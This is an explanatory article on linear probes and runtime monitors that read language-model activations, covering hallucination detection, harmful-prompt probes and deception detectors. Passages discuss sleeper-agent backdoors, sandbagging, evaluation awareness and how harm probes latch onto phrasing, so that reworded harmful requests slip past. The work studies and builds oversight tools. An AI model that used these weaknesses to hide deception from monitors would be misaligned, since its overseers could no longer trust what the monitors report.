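# Probes, decoders and monitors that read a language model's internal state during generation

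## What a language model computes at each token, and where it can be read

Probes, text decoders and monitors are instruments that read the internal state of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, while it generates text. The model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time, and it computes many intermediate numbers to choose each one. Users never see these numbers, which can carry information missing from the text, such as whether a name in the question belongs to a real place or an invented one. Most of the interest in reading them comes from AI safety, where developers want to stop a harmful answer before it appears and to find out whether a model that behaves well in tests would behave well elsewhere. The model that an instrument reads is called the target model.

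### One token's path through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains the design with the prompt "New Orleans is in", which a good model should continue with "Louisiana". The model first looks up a fixed vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called the token's embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 26 in Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B and 96 in GPT-3. In each layer, attention first moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at "in" can include information from "New" and "Orleans". A small neural network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then transforms the vector at each position separately.

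Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing A for the output of attention and M for the output of the MLP, the stream after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ) = h(0) + A(1) + M(1) + … + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)

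where h(0) is the embedding. What one layer writes stays in the stream until another layer removes it. This is why the middle of the model is worth reading: an intermediate result that layer 10 writes and layer 20 picks up sits in the stream in between, even if it never shows in the output.

An activation here means the vector at one layer and one token position. It contains from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers each, so a 500-token answer produces 13,000 residual-stream vectors, or about thirty million numbers.

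After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which yields a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If the vocabulary held only "Louisiana", "the" and "banana", with scores of 5, 2 and 0, the probabilities would be about 95, 5 and under 1 percent. The software then samples a token at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one. This happens outside the network, so the activations up to that point reflect what the model is disposed to write but cannot record which token will be drawn.

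Then the new token joins the text and the process repeats. In practice, the software keeps the attention data for all earlier positions and sends only the new token through the layers, instead of reprocessing the whole text. This works because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. A reading at token 40 therefore doesn't change as later tokens are added, and it reflects nothing about them.

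### Concepts as directions

A single number in an activation rarely means much by itself, because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that a concept can correspond to a direction with two properties. The projection of an activation onto the direction (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation pushes the model's behavior towards the concept.

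The model's structure gives a reason to expect it to represent concepts as directions in the residual stream. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in the unembedding matrix, and the token's logit is the dot product of that row with the final vector. Layers also take their input from the stream through linear maps. Experiments support the idea too, since simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts, and researchers can strengthen or weaken these concepts by adding a vector to the stream.

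Gemma's stream can hold only 2,304 exactly perpendicular directions, but two unrelated directions in that many dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. A model can therefore store many more concepts than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. This idea, called superposition, remains a hypothesis. Linearity also has known exceptions, such as concepts that lie along curved surfaces or across several interacting subspaces. Barez and colleagues treat the linear picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems right.

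A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. They can then read an activation as a short list of labeled features and their strengths.

### What the instruments return, and when they can run

| Instrument | What it returns | What has to run |
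|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score for one property, such as "this answer is harmful" | A small classifier, often a single projection |
| Lens | A ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary | One or two matrix multiplications |
| Text decoder | A description of the activation, or an answer to a question about it | A whole language model |
| Monitor | A decision, such as "stop here" | Readings at token after token, plus a rule for acting on them |

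Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The monitor in *AERIC* (2026), a system for catching harmful dialogue, reached 0.71 on one test set, which means it scored a random unsafe reply above a random safe one about 71 percent of the time. AUROC doesn't require a threshold, but a working alarm does, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that trigger it, also matters. *AERIC* set its threshold for stopping answers so that at most 10 percent of safe cases in a calibration set would trigger it. At a 10 percent rate, a service that gives a million harmless answers a day could face 100,000 false alarms a day, regardless of its AUROC.

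The model computes the activation before it produces the token, so software can score the activation, compare the score with a threshold and hold the token back before any user sees it. This adds the least computation when the software only reuses what the target model has already computed. *AERIC* calls this same-pass monitoring. The decision at each token may depend on activations already available and on the monitor's own earlier scores, but may not require another run of the target model or repeated calls to a separate guard. Most guards are themselves language models that judge the finished text, or judge the growing text again every few tokens. On 63 harmful prompts given to the open model Qwen3-8B, the same-pass monitor added 2.34 percent to the mean response time. A guard designed for streaming text added 79.40 percent, and two guards designed for finished text, which the experimenters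 called after every eight tokens, added 159 and 217 percent.

The other option is to store the activations and read them afterwards. Text decoders mostly work this way, since a second model needs time to write each description. Saving only some layers keeps storage manageable. At two bytes per number, the 500-token answer from Gemma takes up about 60 megabytes across all layers and 2.3 megabytes at a single layer. One can also save only the text, including the prompt, and run it through the target model again. This reproduces the activations, apart from rounding differences, because they depend only on the tokens and the model's weights.

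### Present, used, believed

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Norlandia, a country that does not exist. The model names a city, but a probe classifies Norlandia as an invented place. One could draw three conclusions, from weakest to strongest: the activation contains the information that Norlandia is invented, the model uses that information in composing its answer, or the model believes Norlandia is invented and intends to mislead. People easily move from the weakest conclusion to the strongest, but each needs its own kind of evidence.

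To show that information about a property is present in a model's activations, an instrument must predict the property successfully on examples that weren't used to fit the instrument. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard reasoning that if a classifier can predict a property from the activations, researchers say the model has learned information relevant to that property. The Norlandia question comes from *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemma 2 2B on fifty questions about invented things and fifty about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 1.000. One component of the model also separated obscure real things from famous ones almost perfectly (0.993), which suggests that the signal tracks how well the model knows the thing, rather than just how odd an invented name looks.

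A model's activations can encode information that its output doesn't express. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) applied a probe and the model's own unembedding to the same run of the model on questions about whether one thing causes another. The activations could encode the direction of causation even when the yes-or-no answer failed to express it.

To test whether a model uses information found in its activations, researchers change the activation and see whether the model's behavior changes. They can remove a direction, swap in its value from another input, or add a vector during generation, which is called steering. Steering changes the activation h to h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. Galeone and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B, which habitually wraps JSON, a data format, in code markers. Adding one direction at layers 20 to 25 removed the markers from every answer, although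 the added vector was only 0.6 percent of the activation's length. None of 100 random directions had any effect. They also used the same direction to detect the habit.

Directions that detected invented places were poor at making the model say the places were invented. The difference between the average activations for invented and real things separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less and fabricate more. The experimenters built another detecting direction from the unembedding rows of cautious and confident opening words. It reduced fabrication, but only from about 70 to 40 percent, and lay about 83 degrees from the direction that promotes refusal.

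*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split. Pushing along a refusal direction changed whether the model refused, but pushing along a direction that predicts correct answers had no comparable effect. The few answers that flipped did so whichever way the model was pushed. The proposed explanation is plausible. A model can always open with a refusal, but a correct answer requires a specific fact, which no single direction can supply.

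A probe can also combine features the model uses with features it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B into sparse-autoencoder features. They tested it while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively. Only about 12 percent of the features with the most weight in the probe were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared features flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing equally large sets of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random sets flipped 1 percent. When the researchers chose features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the gap shrank to 12.2 versus 8.5 percent, so the ordering is better supported than the size of the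 difference.

In such tests, a change in behavior is evidence that the model uses the information, but an unchanged answer does not show that the information was unused, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Removal can also be incomplete or damage neighboring concepts.

Belief and intention are harder still to read, because there are no known correct answers to check a reading against. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may do so by reflex, without intending to deceive. A model that lies inside a fictional scenario may be following instructions to play a part. A prompt also sometimes appears to change what the model takes to be true, so a statement that contradicts its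 usual answer could be honest.

One workaround is the model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known hidden trait. A "sleeper agent", for example, behaves normally until a trigger such as the year 2024 appears in the prompt. Barez and colleagues describe a simple probe that picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. Researchers know what such a model will do, but Smith and colleagues point out that its motives are as uncertain as any other model's. Good behavior in a test is also weak evidence if the model has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes that it is probably being tested. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a lens's readings during some safety tests.

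The remaining option is to run several imperfect tests and see whether they agree. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like representation should be mostly accurate on questions the model should be able to answer, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used in producing the model's output. A representation can easily meet the accuracy requirement by accident. Some early truth probes scored over 80 percent on common facts, but fell to between 40 and 60 percent once the test included sentences with "not".

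Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested a similar idea by implanting false facts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, for instance that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350. They checked whether the model applied the fact in indirect tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, whether it defended the fact when challenged, and whether probes found the fact represented like a true one. A model that had only read the claim in its prompt passed the oven test but abandoned the claim when challenged, and probes of its activations still classified the claim as false. Facts implanted by training on tens of thousands of synthetic documents often passed all three tests.

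Training instilled some facts less fully. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. There may be no yes-or-no answer to whether that model believes the law, and Herrmann and Levinstein accordingly treat their four requirements for belief as matters of degree.

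## How a probe is trained and what its accuracy shows

Most of the findings above about invented places, truth and sleeper agents rely on probes. A probe is easy to fit, since it often has only one weight for each number in the activation, but its accuracy is harder to interpret.

### From labeled texts to a score

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The labeled texts were the 450 prompts of XSTest, a public test set with 200 requests that a model should refuse and 250 that it should answer. Tsatsos ran each prompt through the model, recorded the residual stream after every layer and averaged it over the last eight tokens, which gave one vector per prompt and layer. The next step was to standardize each coordinate (subtract its mean, divide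 by its standard deviation), so that none would dominate merely because its values are large. Tsatsos then fitted a logistic regression, the most common kind of probe:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here h is the activation, w the list of weights, b an offset and p the estimated probability that the request is harmful. Suppose activations had only two numbers and training produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. For h = (1.5, 0.5) the score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p is about 0.82. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average penalty, which is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. Here the penalty is 0.20 if the request is harmful and 1.70 if it is harmless. Most software also penalizes large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples perfectly in many ways.

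The difference-of-means method skips the optimization. It subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones, then scores an activation by its projection onto the resulting direction. A handful of examples can be enough. Barez and colleagues explain that the sleeper-agent probe came from contrasts such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed once by "yes" and once by "no". None of the examples contained the trigger or the harmful behavior. The method's drawback is that it ignores how coordinates vary together, whereas logistic regression can give a noisy coordinate less weight.

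The default threshold is p = 0.5, but choosing one on held-out examples and checking it on data from another source is better. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90 percent of the harmful prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19 to 34 percent of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench, another public collection, because the OR-Bench prompts received lower scores.

### Choices that change the result

The best layer to probe varies with the model and the data. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) searched for the layer that best predicts whether a model's answer is wrong. When they read the model's internal state after the answer, the median best layer was 19 out of 28 in the smallest Qwen3 model they tested, 25 out of 36 in the next and 57 out of 64 in the largest. If researchers pick the layer by its test score, the best of several dozen will look good partly by luck. Tsatsos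 therefore chose the layer using only training prompts, and the choice for the Llama model still ranged from layer 12 to layer 23, depending on which prompts were held out.

Token position limits what a probe can detect. A reading at the last token of the prompt comes before the answer is written, so it can't reflect the answer's wording as a later reading can. Averaging over the whole response can dilute a signal that appears in only a few tokens.

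A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the model's activations. If a property holds when exactly one of two activations is high, no weighted sum can separate the cases, but a small neural network (an MLP probe) can. An MLP probe's results are harder to interpret, though, because the probe may compute a property that the target model never computed itself.

How the contrasting examples are built probably matters most. When the harmful prompts come from one collection and the harmless ones from another, a probe can use any difference between the collections to predict the label. XSTest reduces this problem by using the same alarming words in harmful and harmless prompts, as in "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos also tested each probe only on types of prompt it had not seen in training. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best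 classifier that saw only the text reached 0.728. A text-only baseline takes almost no effort to run, and if a probe doesn't beat it, there is little reason to look inside the model.

### Memorization and control tasks

Suppose a probe identifies nouns, verbs and other parts of speech with 97 percent accuracy. The activations may encode grammar, but they also carry the identity of each word, so the probe could have learned the task itself by memorizing, for example, that "dog" is a noun.

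Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used in the real task, part-of-speech tagging, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the random tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can get them right only by memorizing each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. The activations came from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant.

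| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the random one, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the network helped, but dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the usual way to restrain a probe, did not. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Words may be easier to recognize from the first layer because it is closer to the raw text.

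Researchers still use control tasks, adapting the random labels to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

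High selectivity makes memorization an unlikely explanation, but the probe may still be relying on a topic or style that accompanies the label, because such a feature would help with the real labels and not with the random ones. Researchers disagree about what low selectivity means. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48 percent on random tags, which made it look unselective, although other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions whether the probe alone explains success on random labels, since a probe that needed nothing from the activations should do equally well on any activations.

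Alternatively, one can measure how easily a probe extracts the property. Minimum description length measures this as the amount of information needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, so a more complex probe scores better only if it saves more information on the labels than it takes to describe the added complexity.

### Erasing a property to test whether the model uses it

Amnesic probing removes a decodable property from the activations and checks whether the model's behavior changes. Removing a single probe direction w means subtracting the activation's component along it:

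h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

In the earlier example, w·h = 2.5 and w·w = 5, so h′ = (1.5, 0.5) − 0.5 × (2, −1) = (0.5, 1). The score is now the offset, −1, so the probe returns p = 0.27 for every activation changed this way.

Removing the direction a probe reads disables that probe, but the information may survive elsewhere in the activation. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which an activation stores a yes-or-no property y twice, as h = (y, y). Deleting the first coordinate disables a probe that relied on it, but a newly trained probe can use the second. In small models that tracked bracket depth or whether a string of bits had an odd number of ones, new probes recovered essentially all the original accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), retrained probes still identified a text's language more than 99.7 percent of the time after the experimenters removed the directions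 that encoded it.

The original method, from *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), therefore trains a probe, removes its directions and repeats with a new probe until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. *Amnesic Probing* applied this to BERT, an early transformer from Google, which predicted 94.12 percent of words correctly when the words were visible in its input. Erasing detailed parts of speech cut this to 12.31 percent, while erasing the same number of random directions cut it to 56.47 percent. Supplying the correct tags again and retraining the output stage restored accuracy to 92.68 percent. A probe could also find the starts of phrases with 85 percent accuracy, but erasing them did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure.

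The part-of-speech result needs correcting because the method removed 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties and found that random deletions did more damage than targeted ones for two of them. They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between that label's average activation and the average of the rest. LEACE provably removes all linear information about a property. Each method needed to remove only 45 directions for detailed parts of speech. Word prediction accuracy fell to 65.39 percent with mean projection and 70.96 percent with LEACE, against about 94 percent with random deletions. These results strengthen the evidence that BERT uses parts of speech, but they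 also show that much of the original drop came from removing other information.

Removing too little can be equally misleading. On the odd-or-even task, deleting one probe direction from a pretrained model called Mamba lowered its accuracy by only 0.02 percent, but Jiang found that repeated erasure removed almost all of its accuracy. Erasure also did the most damage several layers before the layer where probes did best, so a search for the most readable layer can miss where the model relies on the information.

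A result is convincing only if new probes fail after the erasure, random deletions of the same size do less damage, and restoring the labels repairs most of the damage. Even then, the erasure may have removed something that only correlates with the property. A null result is even weaker evidence, because BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and because linear erasure leaves nonlinear information in place.

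Activation patching tests the reverse, whether inserting the information is enough to change the output. Researchers take the component along w from one run and put it into another:

h₂′ = h₂ + ((w·(h₁ − h₂)) / (w·w)) w

If the second output shifts towards the property of the first input, the model uses something in that component, but the probe's label may still describe it poorly. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features that their truth probe shared with the model, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed from "False" to "True", but accuracy did not rise. The features affected which word the model chose, but removing them did not make a model instructed to deceive any more honest.

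### Wording, topic and new data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones and got over 98 percent accuracy on held-out prompts from the same collections. On two unfamiliar collections of malicious prompts, the probes recognized between 0 and 43 percent. The researchers then replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of these harmless prompts as malicious, including 92 percent in one test. After the prompts were paraphrased, the probes classified 83 to 100 percent correctly.

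So the probes had largely learned phrasing. Two further results support this. Classifiers that only counted words and short word sequences mostly exceeded 95 percent accuracy on the original test, and probes on the first layer, where little processing has happened, reached 94 to 98 percent. Switching to other layers or an MLP did not solve the problem. The models classified at least 96 percent of prompts correctly when asked directly, so the probes failed because of what they had learned.

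For example, suppose one number in the activation tracks harm and another, with twice the range, tracks how-to phrasing. Every harmful training prompt has h = (1, 2) and every harmless one has h = (0, 0). Training with a penalty on large weights then puts twice as much weight on phrasing as on harm, for instance w = (1.6, 3.2) with b = −4. This probe classifies every training prompt correctly, but because harm and how-to phrasing always occur together in those prompts, training can't correct its errors on prompts that have only one of them. It gives a harmless how-to question, (0, 2), a 92 percent probability of being harmful, and a harmful request phrased differently, (1, 0), only 8 percent.

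The collapse in accuracy that Wang and colleagues report may overstate the problem, because accuracy on only malicious prompts doesn't show whether a probe ranks prompts badly or has a badly placed threshold. Tsatsos measured both on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The probes' AUROC, which measures ranking, fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, but at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions. The probes seem to have detected something beyond the wording, but also to have responded to how dangerous a prompt sounded.

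Changing the model hurt the probes' performance much less than changing the text did. When the probes were applied without retraining to later models built from the same base, their AUROC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.027, even though the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

Probes for other properties show similar drops. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes to detect wrong answers on two question sets and tested them on a third, AUROCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language learners' proficiency lost 37.9 percent of their performance on new collections, apparently because they had relied on language and topic.

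### Selecting the directions that transfer

When a probe fails on new data, the activations may lack the information it needs, or the probe may be using the wrong directions. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) distinguished between these explanations for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in which the model was either honest or deceptive. They then tested it on two insider-trading tasks, called Report and Confirm, and on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

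The researchers described the activations by their principal components, perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them, and kept the first 100. Probes trained on the new tasks using only these components did well, so the components contained the information needed for those tasks. The researchers then built a smaller set for each task by repeatedly adding the component that most improved the score on that task, while still training the probe's weights only on the role-playing data. With sets averaging 8 to 15 components, these probes nearly matched the ones trained on the new tasks.

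| Probe (AUROC) | Insider trading, Report | Insider trading, Confirm | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, full activation | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Trained on the new task, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

The components that the role-playing probe weighted most heavily were not the ones that transferred. A probe restricted to those heavily weighted components did about as well as the original. Choosing the components with the most variance also failed on the two harder tasks. Yoo and Skapars suggest that the heavily weighted directions encode surface features of the role-playing scenarios, while the transferable ones encode the contrast between honesty and deception more abstractly. This explanation fits the toy case above.

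The search needed labeled examples from the new task, which a developer facing an unfamiliar kind of deception would not have. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model describe each component from its eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring training examples, and rate how well the contrast between them would generalize. Using the 19 components that got the top rating in two runs raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on Report and from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. These gains were 78 and 25 percent as large as those from the search with labels. On Confirm, the original probe already performed too well for the comparison to be informative.

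Discarding directions whose meaning is tied to the training scenarios therefore looks promising. But the evidence comes from one model and one training set, and the gain was smallest on the task least like the training data. Yoo and Skapars also did not remove the selected components from the running model, so we don't know whether the model uses them when it deceives.

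## What probes detect while a model writes

A probe can score every token of an answer as the model writes it. Researchers have used these scores to look for factual errors, to predict the answer that a model's written reasoning will reach, and to look for lies. Labels for these tasks get harder to obtain in that order. A web search can usually show whether a cited court case exists, and a short program can check a sum, but no such check exists for whether a model believed what it wrote.

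### Invented names, dates and citations

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model makes up. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find hallucinations in answers several paragraphs long that mix true and invented details. They chose to label entities (people, places, dates, citations and so on) rather than claims, because an entity occupies specific tokens, while a claim may not be complete until the end of its sentence. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity and labeled it as supported or not. These labels are noisy, and a human annotator agreed with 84 percent of them in a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia, the labeling procedure caught 81 percent of the errors but also flagged 16 percent of the unchanged entities.

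Often only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may lie entirely in the last digits, so the probe shouldn't have to give "born" a high score. The training penalty therefore shifts gradually from all tokens to the highest-scoring token in each entity:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ · penalty(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ penalty(yₛ, max of pᵢ in s)

Here i indexes tokens and s indexes entities, y is the label (1 for invented), p is the probe's probability, and the penalty is the same as in logistic regression. The weight w is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. At the end of training, if an entity's tokens score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, only the 0.9 counts. The penalty is then 0.11 if the entity is invented and 2.30 if it is real.

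The researchers compared the probes with measures of the model's own uncertainty. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For semantic entropy, the researchers sample several answers, group them by meaning, and measure the spread across the groups. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The last column is for a probe trained together with LoRA adapters, small additions to the model's weights that can also change what the model writes.

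| Test set | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probes' advantage is clearest on long answers. On the short answers in TriviaQA, plain entropy beat the linear probe on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, 0.938 to 0.918. Even on the long answers in LongFact, the linear probe caught only 65 percent of invented entities, and 72 percent with adapters, at a threshold that flagged 10 percent of real ones. Probes of this kind can also miss errors that wrongly connect two real things, since neither is invented.

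The MATH result is surprising because the probes were trained on entities, and a worked solution contains few of them. The probes seem to have picked up a broader signal of error. A further test suggests that this signal mostly doesn't come from an internal representation that the model itself is inventing something. Obeso and colleagues had each model read answers written by other models, and the AUROC typically changed by only 0.02 to 0.04. When Llama reads an answer by Mistral, Llama's activations can't contain information that only Mistral had. Most of the signal must therefore be something a model can derive from reading the text, such as a mismatch between a name and what the model has learned. Larger models also made better detectors, which fits this explanation.

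Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network on Qwen2.5-7B. The AUROC rose from 0.902 to 0.953 on LongFact and from 0.834 to 0.922 on TriviaQA, but fell from 0.965 to 0.955 on HealthBench. On an expanded version of LongFact, the network ranked tokens better than the linear probe, but at its working threshold it found only 8 percent of the hallucinated tokens, compared with the linear probe's 58 percent. These figures need some caution because the reported accuracies are identical to the AUROCs in every row, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and the uncertainty measures have AUROCs as low as 0.30, which means they ranked cases backwards. The results make nonlinear probes worth testing but don't establish how much they help.

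Other probes predict whether a whole answer will be wrong, and can do so before the model writes it. Mrykhin and Malykh compared readings at the end of the prompt with readings near the end of the finished answer, for three Qwen3 models on trivia, school mathematics and medical questions. Their method adds a few vectors, usually about five, to the model's input and trains them with the probe, keeping the model's weights fixed. With readings after the answer, this raised the AUROC for the 32-billion-parameter model from 0.755 to 0.868 on trivia, from 0.704 to 0.783 on mathematics and from 0.737 to 0.838 on medicine. In eight of nine combinations of model and subject, the method using only the prompt still beat an ordinary linear probe that read the finished answer.

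A probe that reads only the prompt must be detecting something about the question, perhaps how hard it is or how familiar its subject is to the model. It predicts failure, but only for a fairly narrow range of questions, since these probes transferred poorly to new question sets. The inserted vectors make the results harder to interpret because they change the activations, so a better score may reflect what the model can be made to compute rather than what it was already computing when it answered.

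### When the answer becomes readable

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a probe can detect the final answer before the reasoning starts, the reasoning may be a justification for an answer the model has already selected.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) probed models solving small arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" The models wrote out each step, including "B = 5" and finally "A = 6". For every layer and token position, the researchers trained a separate linear probe on 10,000 problems to predict the single-digit value of A or B. They tested the probes on 2,000 other problems that shared no equations with the training set.

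Before the reasoning began, the best probes predicted the value of variable A correctly between 18 and 26 percent of the time across nine models from the Qwen, Yi, Llama and Mistral families. For B, which takes only one addition to compute, they reached between 29 and 67 percent. During the reasoning, the best probes for both variables were right at least 93 percent of the time. Accuracy for each variable first passed 90 percent in the equation where the model writes that variable's value. In problems with an extra variable that the answer didn't require, accuracy for that variable never exceeded 44 percent.

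Kudo and colleagues then replaced blocks of activations with those from a different problem. Replacing activations in the later reasoning steps often led the model to give the other problem's final answer, while replacing those in the original question had little effect, so the model appears to use the values it computes along the way. However, the models outside the Qwen family depended somewhat on the question's activations when they wrote the intermediate value of B.

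On other tasks, probes can sometimes predict a model's decision before it starts writing. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, while it answered multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Redux, which covers school and university subjects, the probes predicted the final answer better than chance while the model was still reading the question. On GPQA-Diamond, which has harder, graduate-level science questions, the answer became predictable much more gradually. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model produced any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. Steering the model's internal state along the direction for that decision reversed the decision in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and test. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision.

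The simplest explanation for these differing findings is that a model can recall a fact or settle on a familiar action in one pass, but needs the written steps for a calculation with several stages. Kudo and colleagues suggest much the same, citing earlier work in which probes could predict answers in advance for questions about sport but were less reliable on logical deduction.

An answer might also be readable just because the model is about to write it. Just before a model writes a name, its activations must contain what it needs to produce that name, whether or not it has settled on that name as its answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated being about to write a name from having settled on it, using logic puzzles with several candidate answers. They took activations at the token just before the model's first mention of a wrong candidate,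 in solutions where the right one had not yet appeared. They trained one probe on these activations to predict the next candidate mentioned and another to predict the final answer.

For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next mention was right 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 23.4 percent for guessing. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1 percent of the time, barely above the 18.6 percent for guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two probes were right 86.7 and 24.0 percent of the time, respectively. To check that the final-answer probe could detect an answer if one were present, the researchers added an artificial answer signal to the activations, and the probe detected it at a tenth of its full strength. In the model's conclusion, a probe identified the answer 18 percent of the time sixteen tokens before the model wrote it, 39 percent four tokens before and 86 percent one token before.

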